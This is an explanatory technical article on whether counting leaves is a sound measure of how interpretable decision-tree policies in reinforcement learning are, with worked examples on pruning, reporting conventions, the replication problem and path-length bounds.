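# Leaf count as a measure of how interpretable a decision-tree policy is, and where it misleads

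## Decision-tree policies and why their leaves are counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as the position and speed of a cart), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, or one run of the task from start to finish. Training is a search for a policy with a high return.

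Neural networks often reach high returns, but they have thousands to millions of parameters, and nobody can predict what a network will do by reading them. People who need to check a policy before using it have therefore looked for policies they can read. A popular choice is the decision-tree policy, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to features of the state. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which specifies an action. Researchers often report the number of leaves, L, as the measure of how easily people can understand the policy.

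### A world that needs one test

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, use a two-by-two grid of cells, an example small enough to check by hand. The state has two features, the x and y coordinates of the agent's cell, each either 0.5 or 1.5. The agent can move right, left, up or down. The goal is the bottom-right cell, where x = 1.5 and y = 0.5. Actions taken in the goal earn a reward, actions anywhere else earn 0, and an agent that reaches the goal stays there.

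Since the agent can go on collecting rewards in the goal forever, a plain total would be infinite. The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ·R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ²·R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states at successive steps, R is the reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over any randomness in the starting state and the moves. If the reward in the goal is 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that starts in the top-left cell needs two moves to reach the goal, so its best possible return is 0.99² / (1 − 0.99) = 98.01.

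A tree with a single test achieves this. If x ≤ 1, the agent goes right; otherwise, it goes down. An agent starting at the top left goes right, then down to the goal. An agent starting at the bottom left goes right and reaches the goal in one step. The tree has two leaves, and no policy gets a higher return from any cell.

Other trees do equally well. Adding a test on y under the left branch, so that the agent goes right from the bottom left but down from the top left, gives a tree with three leaves and the same return. Adding a test on y under the right branch too gives four leaves and the same return. Kohler and colleagues call the one-test tree the most interpretable of the trees that act optimally because it has the fewest nodes and is the shallowest.

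In their appendix, they point out that every action is equally good in the goal cell, so a policy that goes left there loses nothing. But that policy uses three actions (right, down and left), and a tree with two leaves can represent only two. When they trained an agent with a standard algorithm that broke ties between equally good actions by their order in a list, this three-action policy was the most likely result. Trees trained to imitate it were optimal less consistently than trees trained to imitate a policy that broke ties at random. A leaf count therefore describes one particular tree, and a smaller tree with the same return may exist.

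### Why count leaves at all

Each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule, whose conditions are the answers along the path from the top of the tree (the root) to the leaf, joined by "and". In the three-leaf tree above, one rule is "if x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, go right". Each state follows exactly one path, so exactly one rule applies to it, and the rules never conflict or need an order of priority. L is therefore the number of rules it takes to write the policy out in full.

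Leaf count is also easy to compute. A program starts at the bottom of the tree and adds up the leaves under each node. User studies are harder to run. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, note that they take time, need a variety of subjects and raise ethical concerns, and that their results hold only for a specific set of users, application and definition of interpretability. A researcher who compares thousands of trees can't run a study on each one, so it is appealing to use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for human understanding.

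An algorithm can also use the leaf count L while building the tree. The simplest way is to set an upper limit on L, called a leaf budget. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, limited their trees to 16 leaves "to maintain interpretability". The other way is to penalize each leaf.

### The cost-complexity formula

The idea of a price per leaf comes from the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman and colleagues, whose method goes by the name CART. It concerns classification, where a tree assigns a label to each example in a dataset. The formula is

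R_α(T) = R(T) + α·L

The procedure starts with a large tree and picks the pruned version T that minimizes R_α(T) = R(T) + αL. Here R(T) is the resubstitution error, the share of training examples that T labels wrongly, and L is the number of leaves in T. The number α, which is zero or larger, sets how much an extra leaf must reduce the error to be worth keeping.

The penalty is there because R(T) alone is useless for choosing a size. More splits let a tree fit its training data more closely, so the error by itself always favours the bigger tree. As Penn State's *Minimal Cost-Complexity Pruning*, a course page on the method, explains, with α = 0 the biggest tree wins, and as α grows without limit only a single leaf remains. In between, the procedure finds the branch that earns its keep least. For a branch that starts at node t, it computes

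g(t) = (error with t as a single leaf − error with the branch kept) / (leaves on the branch − 1)

Suppose a branch with three leaves misclassifies 2% of all training examples, and replacing it with one leaf would raise that to 5%. Then g(t) = (0.05 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.015. Once α exceeds 0.015, the penalty for the two extra leaves outweighs the reduction in error, so the procedure replaces the branch with a single leaf. Repeating this gives a sequence of smaller trees, each nested in the one before. In the course page's digit-recognition example, the tree shrinks from 71 leaves to 63, then 58, then 40.

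L is in the formula because a tree with many leaves is flexible enough to fit noise, not because such a tree is hard to read. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in lecture slides for a machine-learning course at New York University, likewise introduce the number of leaves as CART's way to control overfitting and mention depth as a common alternative. Pruning may well make a tree easier to read, but the original argument for the penalty doesn't depend on that.

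For a policy, the natural translation is to replace error with return and look for the tree with the largest J − α·L. α is then the amount of return one would give up to save a leaf. In the grid world, with the agent starting at the top left and α set to 1, the sums look like this:

| Tree | Leaves L | Return J | J − α·L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One test, on x | 2 | 98.01 | 96.01 |
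| Extra test on y under one branch | 3 | 98.01 | 95.01 |
| Extra tests on y under both branches | 4 | 98.01 | 94.01 |

Under the one-leaf policy, the agent gets stuck against the wall in the top-right cell. The two-leaf tree is the best choice here for any α above 0 and below 98.01, so the exact value of α hardly matters. It usually matters more in real tasks, because return tends to fall gradually as the tree shrinks.

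*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) penalizes size through tests rather than leaves, by training agents with a small fixed penalty for each test they carry out before they act. Under this scheme, a large branch that the agent almost never enters adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas α·L counts each of its leaves in full.

### How the measure entered reinforcement learning

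In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier methods for learning tree policies, going back to the "G algorithm" of 1991, and reported that none of them limited the tree's size or favored a smaller tree for any reason other than performance. Their algorithm starts from a single leaf and splits a leaf only when the expected gain in return passes a threshold. On a simulated robot-navigation task, it produced trees with about a tenth as many nodes as those from the best earlier method they knew of, and achieved a higher average reward.

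Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a policy with fewer nodes is easier to understand. They give three reasons: Quinlan argued in 1987 that people can't comprehend huge decision trees, Michie described in the 1980s how chess experts struggled with a chess program whose explanations took the form of a complex tree, and Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer simpler explanations when all else is equal. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a huge tree is opaque, but much weaker grounds for ranking a tree with 8 leaves above one with 12, which is how papers often use the count. Lombrozo's result also concerns preference for an explanation, which is different from understanding it.

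Another early reason to want small trees was that computers can verify them more easily. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, still a standard method for distillation, which means training a simple policy such as a tree to copy the actions of a neural network. They wanted policies whose safety or stability a computer could prove. Their trees were about ten times smaller than those from the method they built on, which they said made the trees easier to verify. They distinguished their work from earlier tree distillation, which they said aimed at interpretability. VIPER's trees for Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart had fewer than 1,000 nodes. If each test has two outcomes, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, so a tree with 1,000 nodes has about 500 leaves, which is a lot of rules for a person even though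 the tree is small for a solver.

### Two senses of simulatability

The usual authority for the claim that small trees are interpretable is an essay, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed some narrower terms. The most relevant here is simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once". To understand it fully, Lipton wrote, a person should also be able to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time.

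Lipton used decision trees to show that a model can meet one of these two requirements without meeting the other. A tree's total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of a path from root to leaf. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the computation needed to get a single output and the other on the total size of the model.

For a policy, the first sense means working out what the agent will do in a given state. The second means understanding the whole policy well enough to say how the agent behaves in general or whether it could ever do a particular thing. In a tree with 1,024 leaves where every path has 10 tests, finding the action for one state takes 10 comparisons, which anyone can do by hand. But to find out whether the agent ever brakes on an empty road, a reader might have to go through all 1,024 rules.

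The leaf count bears most directly on this second task, because it is the number of rules to read. For the first task it is at best an indirect guide. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues object to node counts because a single decision passes through only some of the nodes, so the total can't fully determine how well a person can understand the policy's outputs. They instead measure the time a program takes to compute an action and the size of that program in bytes, one measure for each of Lipton's senses. Their objection seems right as an argument against using the count for everything, but someone who cares about reading the whole policy still has good reason to look at L.

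Lipton denies that trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He gives no number of nodes at which a tree stops being simulatable. He calls "reasonable" time subjective and adds only that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span no more than several orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to help someone choose between 16 leaves and 64.

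### How researchers justify the count today

Later papers kept the condition on size but mostly left it vague. Topin and colleagues wrote that "sufficiently small" trees are simulatable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticized VIPER on the same grounds, arguing that one can always extract the rules behind an action from VIPER's trees, but that deep trees are not simulatable because people can't do the computations themselves.

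A more recent version appears in *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster way to compute optimal tree policies. The paper describes a tree with bounded depth or a bounded number of leaves as simulatable, because a person can follow the decision path by hand, and decomposable, because each test is an understandable rule. (Decomposability is another of Lipton's terms, for models whose every part has an intuitive explanation.) The first reason is about working out one action, so it supports a limit on depth better than a limit on leaves. A budget of L leaves caps the depth only loosely, at L − 1 tests. The second reason depends on what the features mean, not on the number of leaves.

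Other authors rely on evidence from people who read trees. Cichocki's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (2025), limits the number of leaves and cites a survey by Piltaver and colleagues as showing that this number is among the most important influences on how comprehensible a tree is. This is a better kind of argument than appealing to Lipton's definition, though the survey's participants worked with classification trees.

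Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use leaf count as their proxy for interpretability when they prune trees distilled from neural networks. They chose it because it captures the complexity of a function and stays the same under "syntactic variations". The second property is an advantage over size in bytes, which changes if someone renames a variable or reformats the code.

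They list as a limitation that leaf count may not be a sufficient metric, since the content of the tests may matter a great deal. A larger tree with clearly understandable attributes could be more readable than a smaller one without them. They measured interpretability only through proxies, and they say that controlled user studies are still needed to find out which metrics correlate with human understanding.

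## Counting leaves so that two trees can be compared

Two researchers who count the leaves of the same policy can get different numbers. One of them may have removed redundant branches first, or they may have written the policy as two different trees. A program can easily remove redundant branches without changing any action, but correcting for the choice of tree is much harder.

### The procedure

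Take a driving policy with two features, the distance to the obstacle ahead (0 to 100 metres) and the speed (0 to 10 metres per second):

```
if distance ≤ 20:
    if speed ≤ 3:
        if distance ≤ 30:  coast
        else:              brake
    else:
        if speed ≤ 6:      brake
        else:              brake
else:
    if speed ≤ 8:
        if speed ≤ 9:      coast
        else:              brake
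    else:                  coast
```

As written, the tree has seven leaves. The count should go as follows:

1. Collapse every test whose branches both end in the same action, working up from the bottom. Here "speed ≤ 6" leads to "brake" either way, so a single leaf can replace it. Six leaves remain.
2. Remove leaves that no state can reach, together with the tests that lead to them. Any state that arrives at "distance ≤ 30" has already passed "distance ≤ 20", so the answer is always yes. The same goes for "speed ≤ 9" below "speed ≤ 8". That leaves four. Then collapse again, since both branches of "speed ≤ 8" now end in "coast". Three leaves remain.
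3. Run the policy and mark, but keep, any leaf that no recorded episode reached.
4. If the policy has a separate tree for each part of the action, do this for every tree and add up the leaves.

The three-leaf tree brakes if the distance is at most 20 and the speed is above 3, and otherwise coasts. It gives the same action as the original in every state.

Ringer and Tokic call the first step subtree collapsing and run it after each round of pruning. They note that their tree-building algorithm doesn't penalize unnecessary splits. It splits to make the examples in each leaf more uniform, even if the action stays the same. Suppose the neural network goes left in 80 of 100 example states. A test that divides them into 50 states with 48 lefts and 50 states with 32 lefts makes one group purer, but both leaves still go left. If actions are continuous, leaves with torques of 0.501 and 0.502 are different,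 and merging them changes the policy slightly, so anyone who merges them should state the tolerance.

For the second step, a program can carry the allowed range of each feature down the tree and narrow it at each test. If a threshold falls outside the current range, one branch is impossible. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) checks for thresholds outside the range that the task allows and for tests that an earlier test has already settled. This matters a lot for the paper's method, SYMPOL, because it always trains a full tree, which has 128 leaves and 255 nodes at the depth of 7 used in the paper. After the impossible branches were removed, the trees for five control tasks averaged 50.5 nodes.

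They cleaned some of the trees they compared, but not the ones distilled from neural networks. This probably makes little difference, because standard tree-building software places a test only where training examples fall on both sides of it, so impossible branches should be rare. But a reader has to work this out, and cleaning all the trees the same way would have been simpler.

Range checks also miss some impossible leaves. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, a cell can't contain both a wall and lava, so testing it for lava after finding a wall there is redundant. Marton and colleagues left MiniGrid out of their table of tree sizes because removing such paths would take more sophisticated pruning. Other states satisfy every range and logical constraint but never occur, because no sequence of moves leads to them.

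That is one reason for marking the leaves that no episode reached. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) describes a policy that left much of its tree unused. The policy could choose negative, zero or positive torque, but over 10,000 states visited while it controlled the system, it chose negative torque 7,736 times, positive 2,264 times and zero never. It never used three of the tree's nodes, and removing them left one test and two leaves.

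Reporting only the smaller number for the original policy would be a mistake. An unvisited leaf still determines what the agent does if an unusual state comes up, which may be exactly what a safety reviewer wants to know. Pruning that leaf changes the policy. Even if n independent episodes all miss a leaf, the chance of reaching it in the next one could be about 3/n, or 3% after 100 episodes. With that chance per episode, n misses in a row have a probability of about 5%. Here n should count episodes rather than states, because successive states within an episode depend on each other.

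Adding up trees matters for robots with several joints. Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, compared a single tree that outputs all joint commands with a set of trees that each output one: three trees for a simulated hopping robot, and six each for a two-legged walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. With a cap of 1,024 leaves, the separate trees got an average normalized score of 38.1 and the single tree 29.3. Polenciuc takes this to suggest that splitting up the policy is more efficient under shared limits on complexity. But the cap seems to apply to each tree, in which case six trees could have 6,144 leaves between them, and the extra leaves might explain the gain. (With a cap of 32, the scores were 10.5 and 10.7, so the extra leaves didn't help there.)

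Adding up the leaves of all the trees gives the number of rules to read, which can be far smaller than the number of combined actions. Three trees with 8 leaves each have 24 leaves in total, but a single tree that gives the same combined actions might need as many as 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

### Leaves, tests and nodes

Some papers count leaves, others count tests and others count all nodes. For binary trees, where each test has two outcomes, all three counts give the same ranking, because a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes. A single leaf has no tests, and every larger binary tree can be built from it by repeatedly replacing a leaf with a test and two new leaves. Each replacement increases the number of tests and the number of leaves by one.

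The sizes still have to be in the same unit. Pagallo (1989), in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, measures a tree's size by counting tests, while Marton and colleagues count nodes. A tree of size 63 therefore has 64 leaves by Pagallo's measure and 32 by Marton's. SYMPOL's average of 50.5 nodes is equivalent to about 26 leaves.

In multiway trees, where a test can have three or more outcomes, the number of leaves doesn't determine the number of nodes, because a test with k branches adds k − 1 leaves. A tree with a single five-branch test has 5 leaves and 6 nodes, while a binary tree with 4 leaves has 7 nodes, so the tree with fewer leaves has more nodes. A comparison that includes multiway trees should give both numbers.

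### The same policy in a different order

Ringer and Tokic claim that leaf count stays the same under syntactic variations, which is true for changes to names and formatting but not for changes to the order of the tests.

The smallest example I₃ needs three yes-or-no features. If x₁ is true, the agent goes exactly when x₂ is true; if x₁ is false, it goes exactly when x₃ is true. Testing x₁ first takes four leaves:

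```
if x1:
    if x2: go
    else:  stop
else:
    if x3: go
    else:  stop
```

Testing x₂ first takes six:

```
if x2:
    if x1: go
    else:
        if x3: go
        else:  stop
else:
    if x1: stop
    else:
        if x3: go
        else:  stop
```

The two trees give the same action for all eight combinations of features. The cleaning steps can't turn the larger tree into the smaller one, because every leaf is reachable and no test has the same action on both sides.

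Ordinary software would tend to build the larger tree. Most tree-building algorithms are greedy. They choose the test that is most informative by itself, then repeat this within each branch. If all eight combinations are equally common, knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the action, because the agent goes half the time either way. Knowing that x₂ is true raises the chance of "go" to 3/4. A greedy algorithm therefore starts with x₂ or x₃ and produces a tree with six leaves.

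Pagallo and Haussler (1990), in *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning*, ran a standard greedy algorithm on a larger function of this kind, where two features select which of four others decides the answer. A tree that tests the two selecting features first needs 7 tests, or 8 leaves. The greedy trees made no errors on the test data, but averaged 20.2 tests, or about 21 leaves, over ten runs. A paper that reported 21 leaves would overstate the complexity of the policy by a factor of more than two, even though the count is correct for the tree.

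A tree's leaf count is an upper limit on how many leaves its policy needs. Comparing two leaf counts shows which tree is smaller, but showing which policy is simpler requires more evidence, such as a search for the smallest tree that represents each policy.

### The replication problem

In the six-leaf tree, the test on x₃ appears twice. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) lists identical subtrees among the general limitations of decision trees. Once two branches separate, they can't rejoin, so the tree has to repeat whatever they have in common. Pagallo named this the replication problem. For some policies, no order of tests avoids it.

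Consider a policy that brakes if (a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (aₙ and bₙ), where each letter is a different yes-or-no feature. For instance, a₁ might be "there is a car ahead" and b₁ "the gap is closing". Let T(n) be the number of leaves when the tree tests the features in the order written. If a₁ and b₁ are both true, the agent brakes, which takes one leaf. If a₁ is false, the tree has to check the other n − 1 rules. If a₁ is true but b₁ is false, it has to check the same n − 1 rules again, in a second copy. So

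T(n) = 1 + 2·T(n − 1), with T(0) = 1,

and this gives T(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. One rule takes 3 leaves, two take 7, and five take 63. A person can state those five rules in a sentence. A worse order makes it worse still: testing all five a's before any of the b's gives 112 leaves.

Pagallo and Haussler proved a lower bound that holds for every order. If the rules contain k₁, k₂, …, kₘ conditions and no feature appears twice, any tree for the policy has at least k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ leaves where the answer is no (in the example, "don't brake"). The proof uses the k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ states in which exactly one condition fails in each rule, so the answer is no. Any two of these states fail different conditions in some rule, so some condition y in that rule is false in one state and true in the other. If both states ended at the same leaf, the path to it couldn't include a test of y. Changing y to true in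 the state where it was false would then lead to the same leaf, so the answer would still be no. But the rule would now hold in full, so the answer should be yes. Each of these states must therefore have its own leaf.

For five rules with two conditions each, the bound is 2⁵ = 32 leaves for "don't brake", and the 63-leaf tree has exactly that many. The bound also has a consequence for leaf budgets. Vos and Verwer's limit of 16 leaves excludes any policy with four such rules, because it would need 16 leaves for "don't brake" and at least one for "brake". (This assumes that the features can vary independently. If some combinations never occur, a smaller tree may be enough.)

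One solution is to allow combined tests. With "a₁ and b₁" as a single test, five rules need only five tests and six leaves. Pagallo and Haussler's FRINGE algorithm finds such combinations by joining the last two tests above certain leaves into a new feature, growing the tree again and repeating. On a random function with ten rules, the ordinary trees averaged 93.9 tests and misclassified 24.9% of the test examples, while FRINGE's final trees averaged 10 tests and misclassified none. But much of the complexity has moved into the tests, so comparing a FRINGE tree's leaf count with that of a tree that tests single features would be misleading.

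### Decision lists and decision diagrams

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the decision list, which suits policies like the braking example. A decision list is a series of conditions, each paired with an answer, and its output is the answer for the first condition that holds. The last item is a default, used when no earlier condition holds. The five braking rules become five items followed by the default "don't brake", so the list has 6 items, while the tree has 63 leaves.

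Rivest points out that a list has a simpler structure than a tree, but the decision at each step can be more complex. A list can also be harder to read, because an item far down applies only if all the earlier ones failed, whereas a leaf's rule is complete by itself. This hardly matters in the braking example, where every rule gives the same action, but it matters more when the actions alternate.

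Rewriting a tree as a list does not always make it shorter. Marton and colleagues print an 8-leaf policy for a MiniGrid task, and it becomes a list of 8 items when written in the same order. Converting a tree mechanically can also miss most of the possible reduction. Taking each "brake" leaf of the 63-leaf tree as one item gives 31 items and a default, although six would be enough. Finding the shortest list that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

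A decision diagram tests one feature at a time, as a decision tree does, but its branches can rejoin. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, Bryant (1986) reduces diagrams with two rules: drop a test if both of its branches lead to the same node, and merge identical parts. If every path tests the features in the same fixed order, each function has only one reduced diagram. Two people who agree on the order will therefore get the same size for the same policy, as one would want from a measure.

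The size still depends on the order. For the braking policy, Bryant's formulas give 2n + 2 nodes if each a comes next to its b, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if all the a's come first:

| Rules | Tree leaves, paired order | List items | Diagram nodes, paired order | Diagram nodes, all a's first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 31 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
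| 5 | 63 | 6 | 12 | 64 |

Finding the best order is computationally hard, although in Bryant's experience a person who understands the task can usually choose a suitable one. The gap between trees and diagrams can be even larger than in the table. To decide whether an odd number of ten features are true, a tree has to test all ten on every path, so it has 1,024 leaves, while the diagram has 21 nodes.

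Leaf count is useless for measuring the size of a reduced diagram, because the diagram has only one end point for each action. All the diagrams in the table have two end points, so their size has to be a count of tests or nodes.

Bryant's reduction also exposes a gap in subtree collapsing as Ringer and Tokic define it. Their rule applies only if both branches of a test are leaves. If both branches contain the same larger subtree, the test is just as pointless, but the rule leaves it in place. Anyone counting leaves should first replace such a test with one copy of the subtree.

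### What to state with the count

To compare two leaf counts, a reader needs to know the unit (leaves, tests or nodes), the number of outcomes per test, and whether a test can involve more than one feature. The report should give the count both before and after cleaning, name the cleaning rules, and apply them to every tree in the comparison. It should also include the number of trees, the number of recorded episodes, how many leaves those episodes reached, which algorithm chose the order of the tests, and whether anyone looked for a smaller tree with the same actions.

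For the driving policy at the start of this section, this statement might be enough: "The policy is one handwritten binary tree with single-feature tests. It has 7 leaves as written and 3 after collapsing and range checks. The policy reached all 3 in 100 episodes. We did not search for a smaller equivalent tree." A search would not find a smaller tree here, because a tree with two leaves has only one test and the policy depends on both features. If leaves hold formulas instead of fixed actions, the statement should say so.

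## What the leaf count says about the length of a decision

The path length is the number of tests a person works through to find the agent's action in one state. The leaf count L only loosely limits the path lengths in a tree, and it places almost no limit on the lengths of the paths the agent uses most.

### Bounds for a tree with L leaves

Suppose every test has two outcomes. Each extra level can at most double the number of leaves, so a tree whose longest path has d tests has at most 2ᵈ leaves. The depth is therefore at least log₂ L, rounded up. It is at most L − 1, because the whole tree has only L − 1 tests and no path goes through the same one twice:

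⌈log₂ L⌉ ≤ depth ≤ L − 1

The mean path length, with every leaf counted once, has narrower limits:

log₂ L ≤ mean path length ≤ (L − 1)(L + 2) / (2L)

The lower limit on the mean path length m comes from a random walk that ignores the state and chooses a branch by a fair coin toss at every test. The walk ends at a given leaf with path length d with probability 2⁻ᵈ. It has to end at some leaf, so these probabilities add up to 1, and their average over the L leaves is 1/L. Since 2⁻ᵈ is a convex function of d, its average is at least its value at the mean, 2⁻ᵐ. So 2⁻ᵐ ≤ 1/L, which means m ≥ log₂ L.

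Each test adds one to the path length of every leaf below it, so the sum of all path lengths equals the number of leaves below each test, summed over all tests. The tests can be listed from most leaves below to fewest. If the k-th test has m leaves below it, its branch contains m − 1 tests, none of them among the k − 1 tests earlier in the list. The tree has L − 1 tests in all, so m is at most L − k + 1. The sum is then at most L + (L − 1) + … + 2 = (L − 1)(L + 2)/2, and dividing by L gives the upper limit on the average path length.

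| Leaves L | Depth | Mean path length over leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 4.375 |
| 16 | 4 to 15 | 4 to 8.44 |
| 64 | 6 to 63 | 6 to 32.48 |
| 1,024 | 10 to 1,023 | 10 to 512.5 |

With four leaves, the count nearly determines the length of the longest path, which is two or three tests. At Vos and Verwer's limit of 16 leaves, the longest path can have anywhere from 4 to 15 tests. Small reductions in the leaf count are also hard to interpret. In one example, Ringer and Tokic prune a policy for balancing a pole on a cart from eight leaves to six without losing return. This removes two tests, so the longest path becomes at most two tests shorter and may not become shorter at all.

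### Two trees with eight leaves

A fan controller makes a convenient example. It reads one feature, the room temperature, and has eight settings. One way to write its policy is as a chain:

```
if temp ≤ 20:      off
elif temp ≤ 22:    speed 1
elif temp ≤ 24:    speed 2
elif temp ≤ 26:    speed 3
elif temp ≤ 28:    speed 4
elif temp ≤ 30:    speed 5
elif temp ≤ 32:    speed 6
else:              speed 7
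```

Another is a balanced tree, which starts in the middle of the range:

```
if temp ≤ 26:
    if temp ≤ 22:
        if temp ≤ 20: off
        else:         speed 1
    else:
        if temp ≤ 24: speed 2
        else:         speed 3
else:
    if temp ≤ 30:
        if temp ≤ 28: speed 4
        else:         speed 5
    else:
        if temp ≤ 32: speed 6
        else:         speed 7
```

The two trees give the same setting at every temperature, and both have eight leaves. Every path in the balanced tree has 3 tests. The paths in the chain have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 tests, with a mean of 35/8 = 4.375, the largest possible for eight leaves. The balanced tree is better by either depth or mean path length.

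But the mean gives a leaf that the agent uses all day the same weight as one it uses once a year. The expected path length weights each leaf ℓ by p(ℓ), the share of the agent's decisions that end there:

expected path length = Σ p(ℓ) · d(ℓ)

Suppose the room is at or below 20 degrees 90% of the time, and the other seven leaves share the remaining 10% equally. The balanced tree still takes 3 tests per decision. The chain takes an average of 0.9 × 1 + (0.1/7) × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) = 1.39 tests, so it is now the shorter of the two, although neither tree has changed. With the other seven leaves equally likely, the chain needs fewer tests on average whenever its first leaf gets more than about 48% of the decisions.

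Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) measured simulatability with this kind of average in *Beyond Sparsity*. They trained neural networks with a penalty on the average path length of a decision tree that imitates the network, taken over a reference set of training examples. They considered counting nodes instead, but thought this might penalize a more accurate tree that has short paths for most examples and longer ones for a few outliers. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), explains that they chose average path length because it is exactly the number of true-or-false calculations behind an average prediction. A tree's running time, which some researchers use as a proxy, depends largely on the same number. The method of Topin and colleagues similarly applies a fixed penalty to each test, so the average penalty per action is roughly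 that amount times the expected path length.

### The weights come from the running policy

Wu and colleagues could fix their reference examples in advance, but this doesn't work for a policy because the agent's actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose someone halves all the fan speeds without changing any of the tests. If the weaker fan can't keep up and the room spends 90% of the time above 32 degrees, with the rest spread equally, the chain's expected path length rises from 1.39 to 6.7.

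The usual way to describe where a policy spends its time is the discounted occupancy measure. Xiong and colleagues define it as the expected number of discounted visits to each state under the current policy. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the visits add up to 1 and can serve as weights:

w(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s at step t)

In the two-by-two grid from the first section, changing one action nearly doubles the expected path length. The three-leaf tree tests x first and then, if x ≤ 1, tests y. The agent starts at the top left, moves down, then right, and stays in the goal. With γ = 0.99, the weights are 0.01 for the top left, 0.0099 for the bottom left and 0.9801 for the goal. The two cells on the left take 2 tests each and the goal takes 1, so the expected path length is 1.02. If the action in the top-left leaf is "up" instead of "down", the agent bumps against the wall forever,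 and every decision takes 2 tests.

Discounting makes sense when an algorithm is maximizing a discounted return, but a plain average over recorded steps is probably a better measure of a reader's effort, because a decision late in an episode is as much work to follow as an early one. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method already collects the necessary data. It runs the policy and counts how often the agent passes through each node. Adding up the visits to all the tests and dividing by the visits to the root gives the expected path length. For 7,000 decisions by the fan, the chain's seven tests would have 7,000, 700, 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200 visits. These total 9,700, so the expected path length is 9,700 / 7,000, or about 1.39.

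After removing nodes, their method runs the policy again and collects new counts, because the pruned policy may visit different states. If two trees give the same action in every state, as the fan's two trees do, one set of recorded states is enough for both.

Ringer and Tokic started by assuming that rarely visited nodes matter less, but note that some are crucial for keeping the return high, so their method checks the return before it accepts a cut. The expected path length also gives rarely visited nodes little weight, even when they are crucial. If someone replaced the chain's last five leaves with a single leaf, the tree would have four leaves and the expected path length would fall only from 1.39 to 1.19, but the room would get the same fan speed at 25 degrees as at 40.

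Counting every time step can also exaggerate the difference between two trees. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) measures a policy's complexity by depth, but points out that nobody needs to go through the tree again while the state stays in the same leaf. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the fan never stays at another setting for more than one step before going back to "off". In 7,000 steps there would be about 1,400 changes of leaf, half of them back to "off". Looking up the action only at those changes takes 4,100 tests in the chain, or 2.93 per change, against 3 in the balanced tree. The chain's advantage nearly disappears because most of it came from looking up "off" repeatedly.

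### How short the expected path can be

The shares p(ℓ) set a floor under the expected path length, called their entropy:

H = Σ p(ℓ) · log₂(1/p(ℓ)) ≤ expected path length

The coin-tossing argument proves this too. The random walk ends at leaf ℓ with probability q(ℓ) = 2⁻ᵈ, so the expected path length is Σ p(ℓ) · log₂(1/q(ℓ)). Among all sets of q's that add up to 1, this sum is smallest when q = p, where it equals H.

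If the agent uses all eight leaves equally, H is 3, and the balanced tree can't be improved. With 90% of the decisions at one leaf, H is only 0.75, which is a weaker lower bound than the one test per decision that any tree with a test in it must take. The best arrangement of these leaves puts "off" directly below the root and balances the other seven, which gives an expected path length of 1.29, close to the chain's 1.39. If the features allow any arrangement of the leaves, a result from coding theory guarantees a tree with an expected path length below H + 1.

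The entropy of the leaves is a lower bound on the average number of tests for any tree with those leaves, but another tree for the same policy may divide the states differently. The entropy of the action shares is a lower bound for all of these trees, because merging leaves with the same action never raises the entropy. For a policy that coasts 90% of the time and brakes 10%, this entropy is 0.47 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out a tree that usually needs just one test.

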